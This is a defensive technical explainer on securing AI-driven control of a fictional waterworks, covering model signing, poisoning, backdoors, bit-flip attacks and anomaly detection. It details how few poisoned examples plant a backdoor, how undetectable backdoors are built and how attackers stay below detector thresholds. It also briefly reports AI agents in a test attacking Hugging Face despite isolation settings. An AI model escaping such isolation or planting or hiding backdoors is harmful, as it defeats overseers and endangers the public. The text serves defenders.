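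On October 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published another information sheet, *Hardening Department of War Critical Operational Technology Environments with Zero Trust Principles*. MeriTalk reports that the NSA wrote it mainly for owners of defence and national security networks but says it also applies to other critical infrastructure. The NSA acknowledges that older equipment may not support the controls used in offices, and its announcement sets no deadline.

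The sheet covers AI more extensively than the April guide does. According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the NSA warns that adding AI to OT creates new attack surfaces, and that attackers use AI to automate reconnaissance and develop exploits faster. If attacks become faster, operators will have less time to disconnect a zone by hand, so permanent restrictions between zones will be more valuable.

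A small utility may struggle to do all this. MeriTalk's *DoD Issues Zero Trust OT Guidance* reports that the Pentagon's list for its own OT contains 105 activities, 84 of them minimum targets. Large organisations have trouble even with planning. GAO's *Agencies Need to Fully Address Federal Guidance* (2026) found that 17 of 22 federal agencies had not fully followed selected guidance in their zero-trust plans, and officials cited limited staff and money among the reasons. Those plans were for IT, where equipment is usually easier to change than in OT.

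### How well segmentation contains intrusions

CISA calls segmentation one of the "most foundational and effective" security controls in OT. The reasoning is sound, but there appears to be little measured evidence. The April guide gives no figures on how often segmentation stops an intruder or how much it limits the damage.

Figures on the benefit of segmentation would be hard to collect. A utility has little reason to publish an intrusion that a firewall stopped, and may not know about it. Plants with careful segmentation probably also have better passwords and more security staff, so a simple comparison between plants would exaggerate the benefit.

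Network segmentation can fail when attackers steal credentials for a permitted connection. In December 2015, attackers who had broken into the office networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors used stolen remote-access credentials to cross the boundary into the control networks through a connection meant for staff. They cut power to about 225,000 customers.

A works can at least measure its own exposure by counting the machines an infected computer could contact. Suppose it has 25 office computers, 3 machines in the buffer zone and 12 in OT. On an undivided network, an infected billing computer can contact all 39 others. Under the rules in the table of flows, it can contact only the 24 other office computers and the historian's copy. This is an improvement, but the count doesn't measure how long the remaining boundaries would delay a skilled attacker. A controlled break-in test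 would give better evidence of that, though the testers would have to avoid old devices that might crash.

### Permitted traffic, shared services and exceptions

Attackers can do harm without breaking any firewall rules. A compromised inference service can send an incorrect dose through the conduit meant for doses, and an approved update can contain a poisoned model. CISA notes that attackers in OT can also use a plant's own tools and unauthenticated protocols to imitate normal operation. The firewall then allows their messages because they come from the right machine and are of the right kind.

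Shared services can connect zones that the network diagram shows as separate. If the model server and the billing system run as virtual machines on one physical computer, anyone who controls that computer controls both. A backup server with administrator rights in every zone is another common route between zones.

A cellular modem of the kind CISA warned about after the July 2026 water attacks can bypass the firewall by connecting a PLC directly to the internet. Isolation that depends on software settings also needs particular care. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its July cybersecurity tests had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, despite software settings meant to isolate the agents.

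Exceptions also accumulate. An engineer adds a rule to give a contractor access for a weekend, and nobody removes it afterwards. At one forgotten rule a month, an allowlist that began with 11 entries would have 131 after ten years, and few people at the works would remember what most of them were for. Each temporary rule should have a named owner and an expiry date, after which the firewall deletes it automatically. Permanent rules also need regular review, but the reviewer must know about the rare flows, because removing a rarely used rule may block the next model update.

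## Integrity checks on the model, from training data to running memory

The firewalls at the fictional waterworks let an approved model reach the server twice a year, and they would also let a poisoned one through. Each integrity check compares data, a file or memory with an approved version, so it can detect a change made after approval but not a fault already in that version.

### Records of the training data

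The historian stores a row of four readings every minute, or about 262,000 rows in the half-year between retrainings. A small program can hash each day's rows at midnight, together with the previous day's hash, and send the result to a machine that the historian cannot write to. If an intruder in June edits a row from March, the hash for that day no longer matches the stored one. Recomputing the hashes doesn't help the intruder, because the other machine still has the originals.

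An intruder can edit the current day's rows until the program hashes them at midnight. Hashing every hour would shorten that window, but no hashing schedule would catch a sensor message that was false when it arrived, because the program would hash the false reading.

A provenance record adds the history of each row, such as which probe measured it and when a technician last calibrated that probe. If the works discovers in August that a probe was fouled throughout May, engineers can look up which models were trained on its readings. A bill of materials does the same job for software, listing the libraries, training code and any pre-trained model in a release, with their versions. The two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, both have fields for models and datasets. When somebody reports a flaw in a library, an engineer can check the list and find out in minutes whether the dosing server uses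 it, although the list won't stop an attack.

The file format also matters. Many developers save models in pickle, a Python format that can hold instructions which run as soon as a program opens the file. A malicious file could therefore take over the server. Since early 2025, the PyTorch library has by default blocked arbitrary instructions in such files. Formats such as safetensors are safer because they hold only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. This protects the server, but a backdoored model could still endanger the water, because its weights are also just numbers.

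### One signature for the whole release

The people who train a model are often not the people who deploy it, which is the main reason that the Open Source Security Foundation, or OpenSSF, gives for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that covers a whole release with one signature. For the dosing model, it would work like this:

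1. The signing program hashes every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the code that rescales the readings.
2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and stores the result in a separate file beside the model.
4. The server later checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the results with the list.

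Signing only the weights would leave the configuration open to an easy attack. For example, the configuration might contain a factor that converts the chlorine probe's signal to milligrams per litre. If an attacker doubles that factor, the model reads 0.5 mg/L as 1.0 mg/L and lowers the chlorine dose. The signature is still valid because the weights haven't changed.

Signing each file separately would still let an attacker combine the configuration from the April release with the weights from October. Every file would carry a genuine signature, but if the two releases scale turbidity differently, the combination would give wrong doses. A single manifest prevents this because it specifies which files belong together.

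According to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, the manifest and its signature are stored in one file, which uses a format from the open-source signing project Sigstore. Sigstore also offers "keyless" signing, in which developers prove their identity by logging in to an online account instead of guarding a long-lived key. This is convenient for a public model, but the signature's security then depends on the account. The OMS format also accepts private certificates and plain keys, which suit an isolated plant better.

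In June 2025 Maruseac and colleagues were still planning to add details such as training-data sources and the model version. Until the format has its own fields for these, the works can put the version number, dataset hashes and bill of materials in ordinary files and include them in the manifest.

### Loading the model

The signature is useful only if the program that checks it is genuine. Secure boot addresses this with a chain of checks. A key fixed in the server's hardware verifies the first program that runs, which verifies the operating system, which verifies the inference service. The inference service then verifies the model.

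A common mistake when loading a model is to check the file on disk and then open it a second time to load it, which lets an attacker swap the file in between. The service should read the file into memory once, hash that copy and load the model from it.

An attacker can also reinstall an old release. Suppose the works finds that its April model was poisoned and replaces it in October. The April files still have a valid signature, so they pass every check described so far. To prevent this, the server can keep the lowest acceptable version number in a hardware counter that only goes up, and refuse anything older.

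This rollback protection conflicts with ETSI's advice that operators should be able to restore a known good state. If October's model turns out to be bad, the counter blocks the return to April's. The works can sign the April files again under a higher version number, which takes a deliberate decision by the person who approves releases. The works should rehearse this, because otherwise somebody will switch off the check during an emergency.

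Secure boot protects the server, and remote attestation gives the PLC's gateway evidence that it worked. The gateway sends the server a fresh random number, and the server's security chip signs it together with the hashes it recorded at start-up. The gateway compares those hashes with an approved list and refuses doses if they differ. The random number stops an attacker from replaying an earlier response.

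Older controllers usually lack such a chip. Chen, Poskitt and Sun (2021) discuss two alternatives in *Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions*. The first is to request a checksum of the device's memory and time the reply, which should come late if the device is hiding a change. This generally requires access to the firmware, which manufacturers may not give. The second is to check the device's behaviour. They trained neural networks on offline copies of the PLC programs from a small but realistic water-treatment plant to predict each command from the PLC's inputs. The predictions exposed all 120 code changes that had an effect, but a change activated only by a rare trigger would stay hidden until the trigger occurred.

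The same idea is easier to apply to the dosing model, because the works already has an exact copy. The monitoring agent can run its own copy of the approved model on the readings in the historian and raise an alarm if the copy's dose differs from the recorded proposal by more than a rounding error. This requires no new connection between zones. It would expose a swapped file or a changed weight as soon as either produced a wrong dose, but it would miss a backdoor in the approved model, because both copies would contain it.

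### CyFence and the limits of secure boot

Secure boot checks software before it runs. Longari, Pozone and colleagues (2025) point out in *CyFence* that an attacker who exploits a memory flaw in a running program does not have to change the approved file. They accept that the controller may be compromised and instead protect a small check on its output.

CyFence uses TrustZone, a feature of many ARM processors that divides the chip into a secure and a normal state. Code in the normal state cannot read or change memory in the secure state. The secure state holds the sensor inputs, the controller's approved settings, a check on each output and the response to a failed check. The researchers run the controller in the normal state because a large program in the secure state would be harder to verify, particularly one that used machine learning, and every update to it would give attackers another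 way in.

Researchers tested CyFence in a simulation of a car's anti-lock braking system. Without an attack, the car needed 62.9 metres to slow from 126 to 18 km/h. An attack that changed the controller's target for wheel slip added 27.8 metres. With CyFence, the system detected the attack after 0.18 seconds and switched to a backup controller, and the car needed only one extra metre.

The braking loop has 5,000 microseconds for each cycle. On a modest development board, CyFence added 27 microseconds when it looked up its limits in a stored table and 502 when it calculated them. The researchers call both negligible. That seems fair for the lookup, which takes about half a percent of the cycle, but the calculation takes 10%, which could be too much for a controller that already uses most of its time. Either delay would be negligible in a loop that runs once a minute.

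CyFence never examines the controller's code, so it isn't a form of attestation. It also trusts the sensor readings that arrive over the network. Its limits on controller output come from control theory for simple linear controllers, where any output within the limits still brings the system to its target, but a trained model gives no such guarantee. The works could still protect its own range and rate checks by running them in a secure state.

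### Poison that arrives before the signature

A model poisoned before the works signed it will pass all these checks. How likely that is depends partly on how much data an attacker has to corrupt, and recent experiments suggest that very little can be enough.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training data that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. One hundred poisoned documents were too few to create the backdoor, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

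Two later papers also found that a small number of poisoned examples can compromise a model, though their thresholds differ widely. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs designed to make a 4-billion-parameter model issue hidden commands to software tools. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up 49% of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) studies small add-ons that adapt an existing model. It found that 23 examples reliably planted a backdoor in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 15 or fewer did so in a larger one. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 95% to 97% throughout, so a standard test would have shown nothing unusual.

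A limit on the *share* of data from outside sources is therefore weak protection, because adding clean data may not dilute the poison. An attacker who falsified sensor messages for a little over four hours would produce 250 false rows, but that threshold can't be assumed to apply to the dosing model. A small model that fits four readings to a dose is very different from a language model, and poisoning it may take far more false rows or far fewer.

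The small number of inputs also helps the defender. An engineer can test 6.25 million input combinations on the four-input model, so a backdoor would escape detection only if its triggers all fell between the tested combinations.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some models can contain backdoors that no practical test can detect. In the paper's example, a dishonest company trains a classifier for a customer and keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can slightly alter any input to make the classifier give whichever answer the company wants.

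The first method works on any classifier. The company adds a hidden routine that treats part of the input as a message and another part as a digital signature on it, and changes the answer if the signature is valid. A customer who can only submit inputs and read answers has no practical way to find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original, because that would require forging a signature. But a customer who can inspect the weights might notice the routine.

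The method needs an input large enough to hold a signature. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, but four 12-bit sensor readings total only 48 bits. If the dosing model read 240 values, an attacker could hide a signature in the last three bits of each, 720 bits in total, and hardly change the readings. This is another reason to prefer a model with few inputs.

The second method stays hidden even if the customer inspects the weights. Some training methods begin by drawing random numbers that stay in the finished model. The company draws these numbers from a slightly different distribution that contains a secret pattern, then follows the approved procedure and uses the approved data. To find the pattern, the customer would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. One version of the proof relies on the difficulty of lattice problems,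 which also underlie newer encryption standards, and another on the difficulty of finding a hidden cluster in a large random network.

The second method covers only two kinds of model, both with a single hidden layer. "Efficient" means that the test's running time grows only moderately with the size of the model, so the theorem does little to rule out detection in a model small enough to search exhaustively. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, add that for the lattice version, an outsider without the key can find inputs that fool the model even better than the backdoor does, so that kind of backdoor gives the dishonest company no real advantage.

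Bogdanov and colleagues construct a stronger backdoor for deeper networks. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even unlimited computing power would hardly help to distinguish them. The backdoor gives the attacker pairs of very different inputs that the model treats as almost identical, so a dangerous situation could look like a harmless one. But the attack requires a fixed random first layer that compresses many inputs into far fewer values, so it is irrelevant to a model with four inputs and more worrying for one that processes camera images.

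*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 method to modern image classifiers, which are closer to the models that companies use. In one test on pictures of blood cells, the trigger caused the model to put 96% of the images of one cell type in a chosen wrong class, compared with 19% for a clean model, and overall accuracy stayed at 98%. In another test, with photographs of deer, overall accuracy fell from 94% to 89%, which a customer who knew what accuracy to expect might well have noticed.

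Popular detection tools are poorly suited to such attacks. Neural Cleanse, for example, searches for an unusually small change that pushes every input into the same class. According to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), it works on triggers such as a patch in the corner of an image but can miss triggers spread across the whole input. The paper describes another backdoor that no efficient test can find, under its own hardness assumption.

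### What poisoned data alone can hide

In the 2022 proof, the attacker controls the training program. An attacker who can only falsify records in the historian has much less power, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker cannot plant a backdoor as secret as a cryptographic key.

If an attacker installs a secret rule for recognising triggers by labelling 1,000 training examples, the ordinary training procedure has learned the rule from those examples. A defender with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same procedure and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn, it was also too hard for the model, and the attack fails.

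Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the secret was simple, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together. When recovering the secret was as hard as solving a known cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

The main weakness is that the defender needs examples of inputs marked as triggers. Before an incident, the works has none and may not suspect that any triggers exist. Kaneko acknowledges this and claims only that a defender who has such examples can reconstruct the rule, not that a defender can detect a backdoor in the first place. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves around a secret. The paper is a single-author preprint, but the proof's central step is short enough for a reader to check.

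### Controlling the training

If the strongest backdoors enter through the training program and its random numbers, the works should control both. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it drew them fairly, or that several servers generate them jointly, so that the numbers can be trusted if at least one server is honest. The trainer would also have to prove that it ran the agreed procedure, and producing that proof takes much more computing than the training itself.

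For a model as small as the dosing model, there is a cheaper way:

1. The engineer fixes the training data, code and settings, and publishes their hashes.
2. Only then does the works choose the starting number for the random generator, for example from the next national lottery draw. An engineer who chose it could try thousands and keep the one with the most useful flaw.
3. The engineer and a second person, perhaps at a neighbouring utility, each train the model on their own machine.
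4. They compare the hashes of the two results, which should be identical if both machines use the same software and do the arithmetic in the same order.

This prevents either person from inserting a secret pattern, unless the agreed code already contains one. It does not protect against false rows in the historian, which both would use. It also fails if a supplier designs the model and keeps the method secret, a case that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave unresolved.

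Training a delivered model a little further on clean data is a weaker remedy. Souly and colleagues found that it gradually reduced the effect of one backdoor, but signature-based backdoors can survive it. Adding random noise to the inputs works only if the defender knows roughly how large a change the trigger needs, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan for a larger change.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

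Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare their defense in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. Their method runs the suspect model on random inputs, never on the input that matters, and works out the answer for that input from the results.

As a simplified example, suppose the right dose rises in a straight line with turbidity, and an attacker has planted a backdoor that makes the model give a wrong dose at a turbidity of 4. The works picks another value at random, say 2, and runs the model at 2 and at 3, the midpoint between 2 and 4. If the outputs are 1.2 and 1.3 mg/L, the works can calculate the dose at 4 as 2 × 1.3 − 1.2 = 1.4 mg/L without giving the model the input that triggers the backdoor.

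A random question may still trigger the backdoor by chance, so the method repeats the process and takes the median. If the backdoor affects 1% of the questions, each pair of answers has at most a 2% chance of being wrong. With 15 independent pairs, at least eight would have to be wrong to control the median. The probability of that is less than one in a billion.

The proofs cover only problems where the true answer is close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. Impressively, they make no assumptions about the suspect model that the defender cannot test. But most people use neural networks because they don't have a simple formula for their problem. If chlorine demand is almost linear, the works could fit its own linear model and do without the suspect one. The method seems more useful for problems where the general shape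 is known but fitting it from scratch would take a lot of resources.

### How one flipped bit changes a weight

A model can pass every check at loading and change afterwards in memory. Computers usually store a weight as a 32-bit number with one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent and 23 for the remaining digits. The exponent sets the size of the number, so an error there does the most damage. For a weight of 0.5, the remaining digits are all zero:

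| | Exponent bits | Exponent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 01111110 | 126 | 2^(126 − 127) = 0.5 |
| After the top bit flips | 11111110 | 254 | 2^(254 − 127) ≈ 1.7 × 10^38 |

At the works, such a weight would probably produce an absurd dose, which the range check would reject. If the lowest exponent bit flips instead, the weight becomes 1.0. This smaller error could do more harm, because the model may then propose a wrong dose that is within the limits.

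In 2019 Rakin, He and Fan used software to flip bits in an image classifier's 93 million bits of weights. Flipping 13 carefully chosen bits cut the classifier's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, whereas flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Their attack assumed that somebody could flip the chosen bits. One way is Rowhammer, in which a program reads some rows of a memory chip so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to do this on a separate graphics card, the type of processor that runs most large models. They found eight bits they could flip on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with its error correction switched off.

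Two of those bits could line up with the top exponent bit of a weight stored in 16 bits. One flip reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, from 80.26% to 0.08%, and the other reduced it to 0.02%. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect. The researchers found no suitable flip for 32-bit weights, though they expected a longer search to find one. Two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080, showed no flips.

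The attacker's program has to run on the same card as the model. That can happen in a shared cloud, but if a site server runs only the dosing model, the attacker would first have to break into it. This is one more reason to keep the closed-loop model on site.

NVIDIA recommends error-correcting memory against these attacks. It stores extra bits with the data that let the hardware correct one wrong bit in a small block and detect two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more powerful attack that gets past this protection. On four NVIDIA cards with error correction off, the attack caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, up to 23,500 times as many as earlier attacks.

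They then switched error correction on for the A6000. They caused 94 errors in four sections of its memory, or about one an hour, that the hardware detected but could not correct. Each made the card unusable until it was reset. They also found one three-bit error that the hardware treated as a single-bit error, so it flipped a fourth bit and kept running. They used both kinds of error to take full control of the host computer, from which an attacker could change any weight directly.

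GPUThor did not work on the newer cards tested, or on cards with some other types of memory. Newer chips can count how often a program opens each row and refresh the neighbouring rows in time, which deals with the cause. On an affected card, an administrator can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, but the error counter largely stops after a few thousand, so an alarm has to react early.

### Error correction, hashes and checksums

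Error-correcting memory checks data whenever the processor reads it. The GPUHammer paper by Lin and colleagues reports that error correction on the A6000 takes up about 6.5% of the memory and slows machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. It protects only against physical errors, because if an intruder changes a weight with an ordinary write, the hardware computes new check bits for the false value.

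A hash of the weights in memory would detect such a write. At 500 megabytes a second, hashing the 2-megabyte dosing model takes 4 milliseconds, so the server can do it before every proposal. A 14-gigabyte language model would take 28 seconds, so its operator would have to check it less often.

The gap between checks then matters. An hourly hash could miss the whole 40-minute fall to 0.8 mg/L that the works' limits allow, whereas a check every ten minutes would limit the fall to about 0.1 mg/L. An attacker who knows the timetable could also change the weights just after one check and restore them just before the next. Checking at random times makes this risky for the attacker. If checks come every ten minutes on average, a change that lasts 30 minutes has only about a 5% chance (e^−3) of escaping detection.

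A checksum for each layer takes less computation than a hash. The simplest kind treats the stored weights as whole numbers and adds them up. If a layer's total is wrong, the server can reload that layer alone. It can also check one layer at a time between other tasks, which helps with a large model.

But a plain sum is easy to defeat. Suppose two weights in a layer are stored as 40 and 100. Flipping one bit raises the first to 104, and flipping the same bit in the second lowers it to 36, so the total is still 140. An attacker who can choose which bits to flip only has to find such pairs.

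The remedy is to multiply each weight by a secret random number before adding, and keep the remainder after division by a large prime *p*. An attacker who doesn't know the secret numbers then has a 1 in *p* chance of preserving the checksum. For a prime of about 4 billion, that is small enough for most purposes. The secret numbers must be stored where the attacker cannot read them, such as in the secure state that CyFence uses. The checking program must be kept there too, since an intruder who controls it can make it report success.

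| Check | What it detects | Cost | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a block, on each read from memory | About 6.5% of memory and a 3–10% slowdown on the A6000 | Some triple errors, and ordinary writes by an intruder |
| Periodic hash | Any change present at the time of the check | 4 milliseconds for the dosing model, 28 seconds for 14 gigabytes | Changes that the attacker reverses before the next check |
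| Plain checksum per layer | Most accidental changes, and which layer they are in | About one addition per weight | Pairs of changes that cancel out |
| Secret checksum per layer | Nearly any change present at the time of the check | One multiplication and one addition per weight, and a protected place for the secret | Changes between checks, or theft of the secret |
| Second copy of the model | Any change that alters the current dose | A second computer | A fault that both copies share |

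Because the dosing model is so small, the works can cheaply use error-correcting memory, hash the model before every proposal and keep a second copy. For a large model on a graphics card, the best compromise is probably to check the layers continuously, one after another, with a secret checksum.

### Models that keep learning

Most of these checks need a fixed reference. Suppose a supplier offers the works a dosing model that updates its weights every night using the day's readings. By the next morning, the model no longer matches its approved hash, so staff can't use the hash to tell a routine update from an attack.

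If the works let the training machine sign each new version automatically, the signature would show only that the version came from that machine. Anyone who took over the machine could sign whatever they liked.

A better reference is the history of updates. The works saves the starting weights, the update program and a hash of each day's readings. A second machine repeats the night's update and compares the result. This takes seconds for a small model and detects any change to the weights that didn't come from the recorded data. The check cannot detect false readings, which now reach the model within a day rather than at the next retraining.

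An attacker can use this to change the model slowly. If the works rejects only updates that change the typical dose by more than 0.02 mg/L, an attacker can falsify the chlorine readings just enough to lower the dose by 0.005 mg/L a night without triggering the rule. The dose would then fall from 1.2 to 0.8 mg/L in 80 days. The works should therefore also compare each version with the last one that a person approved. It could keep 1,000 recorded situations, including storms, and stop the updates if the new model's dose for any of them differs from the approved model's by more than 0.1 mg/L. The attack would then reach the limit after about 20 days.

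The approved model also goes out of date, so someone has to approve a new one from time to time. If that person approves one whenever the limit stops the updates, without finding out why the dose has moved, the attacker gets another 20 days. Recovery also takes planning, because a works that keeps backups for only 30 days may find that they all date from after the attack began.

It is also unclear whether a backdoor could build up in the same way. If the absolute number of poisoned examples matters, as in the language-model experiments, ten a day would reach 250 in 25 days. But clean data gradually weakened one of those backdoors, and a model that learns every night receives plenty of clean data.

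Nightly learning hardly seems worthwhile for chlorine dosing. The works could retrain the model every month instead of twice a year, freeze each version and test it before release. The model would be a few weeks behind the latest readings, but every check that needs a fixed reference would work again.

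## Anomaly detection in sensor and process signals

A false reading with a valid authentication code passes every integrity check. At the fictional waterworks, it can change the chlorine dose within a minute and the next model within months. Anomaly detection looks for such readings by comparing sensor readings with what the process should have produced. This comparison can reveal false readings because the water and chlorine still obey the laws of physics when an attacker changes the messages on the network.

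### Predicting the next reading

A typical detector predicts the next measurement, subtracts the prediction from the value the sensor reports, and tests whether the difference, called the residual, is too large.

At the works, the normal dose of 1.2 mg/L should leave 0.5 mg/L at the probe after 0.7 mg/L has reacted. If the probe reads 0.65 mg/L, the residual is 0.15 mg/L above the prediction. The false flow reading described earlier, which doubles the dose, would raise the probe reading to 1.7 mg/L and the residual to 1.2 mg/L. The monitoring agent could find this discrepancy in the historian's records even though the model's proposals looked normal.

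The prediction must allow for delays, because treated water takes time to reach the probe. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo et al., 2016) describes experiments on a water-treatment testbed where the acidity responded 35 time steps after the acid pump switched on and 20 after it switched off.

An autoregressive model predicts a signal from its own recent values, whereas a state-space model also uses the commands sent to the equipment. If the prediction starts from the last reading, an attacker who falsifies that reading also moves the next prediction. By adding 0.05 mg/L every minute, the attacker can make the reading wrong by 0.5 mg/L after ten minutes without any residual exceeding 0.05 mg/L. A prediction based on the dose doesn't move with the false reading, so the attacker can't accumulate errors in this way. However, the amount of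 chlorine that reacts changes with the water, so the works has to update its figure of 0.7 from recent readings. An attacker who falsifies those readings slowly can therefore still shift the prediction to some extent.

### The chi-squared and cumulative-sum tests

Sensors are noisy, so a residual is rarely zero. The chi-squared test compares it with the usual noise. For one signal, the detector calculates *z* = *r*²/*σ*², where *r* is the residual and *σ* is its standard deviation in normal operation. If *σ* is 0.05 mg/L, a residual of 0.15 mg/L gives *z* = 9. Normally distributed noise pushes *z* above 10.83 in only 0.1% of tests, so a plant might set its threshold there. The detector would then raise an alarm for a residual above 0.165 mg/L, but not for one of 0.15 mg/L.

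With several signals, the formula becomes *z* = *r*ᵀΣ⁻¹*r*, where *r* is the list of residuals and the matrix Σ describes how much each residual varies and how they vary together. Suppose two chlorine probes usually err in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.9. If both read two standard deviations too high, *z* is only about 4. If one reads two standard deviations too high and the other reads two too low, *z* is 80, because such opposite errors almost never happen by chance.

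The chi-squared test treats each minute separately, so it misses a small error that persists. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

*S*ₖ = max(0, *S*ₖ₋₁ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*), with an alarm when *S*ₖ > *t*.

The allowance *b* is slightly larger than the average size of a normal residual, so the total tends to fall back to zero. The detector also resets the total to zero after an alarm. If *b* is 0.05 mg/L, the threshold *t* is 0.5, and there is no noise, a steady residual of 0.15 adds 0.1 to the total each minute. The total reaches 0.5 at the fifth minute, which does not exceed the threshold, and 0.6 at the sixth, which raises the alarm. A residual held at 0.05 never raises an alarm because it adds nothing to the total.

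An attacker needs full control of the reading to hold the residual at exactly 0.05. If she only adds 0.05 to a genuine reading, the sensor's noise remains. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.05, the average size of the residual rises to about 0.058, and the total typically reaches the threshold after about an hour.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector that tests a plant's signals once a minute runs 525,600 tests a year. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it raises about 525 false alarms. Suppose the plant has one 60-minute attack during the year, and the detector raises an alarm in 90% of those minutes. That adds 54 true alarms, so only about 9% of the year's alarms are real. Attacks are so rare that even a small error rate on normal readings produces most of the alarms, which statisticians call the base-rate problem.

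The 54 true alarms all occur within one hour, whereas false alarms are about 17 hours apart on average. The works could require two alarms in a row, and would then expect a false pair only about once in two years if false alarms were independent, but they cluster in practice because a fouled probe or a storm can distort the readings for hours.

An alarm is useful even when the cause is a fault, such as a fouled probe, rather than an attack. Abshari and Sridhar (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems Security*, criticise earlier reviews for concentrating on attacks and neglecting faults, and point out that software errors triggered the 2003 blackout in the north-east of North America, which affected 50 million people. They argue that detecting a problem in time matters more to operators than classifying it. That is reasonable for the first few minutes, but operators then need to know the cause,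 because faults and intrusions require different responses.

Urbina and colleagues recommend reporting the average time between false alarms instead of the false alarm rate as a percentage. An operator learns more from "one every 17 hours" than from "0.1%", which means little without knowing how many tests are run and how often attacks occur.

### Measuring the damage of an undetected attack

An adaptive attacker who knows the threshold can keep every test result just below it, so the detection rate is zero for any detector. Urbina and colleagues instead measure how far such an attacker can push a chosen quantity per unit of time, and plot this against the average time between false alarms. A better detector allows less damage for the same average time between false alarms.

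Their attacker knows the model of the process, the test and its threshold. Suppose she controls the chlorine reading and the waterworks predicts each reading from the last. A fixed threshold of 0.165 mg/L lets her add 0.165 mg/L every minute, or 1.65 mg/L in ten minutes. The CUSUM rule above lets her add 0.55 mg/L in the first minute, which brings the sum to its threshold, and then only 0.05 mg/L a minute, for a ten-minute total of 1.0 mg/L. The fixed threshold allows a smaller total error for the first four minutes and a larger one after that.

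Urbina and colleagues tested such attacks on Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized plant in Singapore. One stage adds acid to the water, and a pH below 5 damages the filters and pipes. Crude attacks were easy to catch, though only CUSUM detected the one that kept the acid pump on while it was reported as off. The adaptive attacker was much more successful. Against a linear model, she could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes. She needed more than five minutes against a more complex nonlinear model, but none of the models could stop her indefinitely.

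In another stage, the attacker tried to overflow a tank by making the reported level rise more slowly than the real one. The plant could prevent a spill with a fixed threshold only by accepting many false alarms, while CUSUM could prevent one with a false alarm about every 170 minutes. The researchers consider that tolerable, but it is more than eight false alarms a day for a single tank. This rate is also a rough estimate, because they measured false alarms over only eight hours.

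CUSUM had the same advantage in traffic from a working American water facility with more than 100 PLCs. There, a model that predicted a signal partly from a closely correlated one limited the attacker further, as long as the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

The controller can also limit the damage. In a simulated power grid, the attacker manipulated the equipment that regulates the frequency. A controller that responded only to the current error left a lasting deviation, while one that also added up past errors eventually cancelled it. Adding up past errors didn't help against false sensor readings, and the correction may come too late, since a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators.

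An attacker can raise some alarms and may still go unnoticed. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes attacks that raise no alarms from "hidden" attacks, which raise them at the normal false-alarm rate. *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021) uses hidden attacks as its model of an advanced attacker. The detector at the works raises about ten false alarms a week. If these were independent, a week without any would happen by chance less than once in 20,000 weeks, so it would be suspicious. A hidden attack keeps the alarm rate normal, and the attacker can make a larger change each time it raises an alarm.

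### Hiding an attack from a learned detector

Many recent detectors learn normal behaviour from data instead of using equations. One popular type uses an autoencoder, a neural network trained to reproduce its own inputs. An autoencoder trained only on normal readings usually reproduces unusual ones badly, so the detector raises an alarm when the average error is too large.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, tested whether an attacker could disturb a water network and send false readings that hid the disturbance from such a detector. They used BATADAL, a dataset from a simulated network with 43 sensors, and WADI, a real water-distribution testbed in Singapore from which they took 82. They compared three methods:

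- **Replay:** the attacker sends readings recorded at the same time on an earlier day. This requires no knowledge of the detector.
- **Iterative:** the attacker has a copy of the detector and its threshold, and repeatedly adjusts the reading that contributes most to the error.
- **Learned:** the attacker knows only the general type of detector. She trains her own autoencoder on recorded normal readings and uses it to make abnormal readings look normal.

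| What the attacker falsifies | Share of attack time detected, BATADAL | Share of attack time detected, WADI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 68% |
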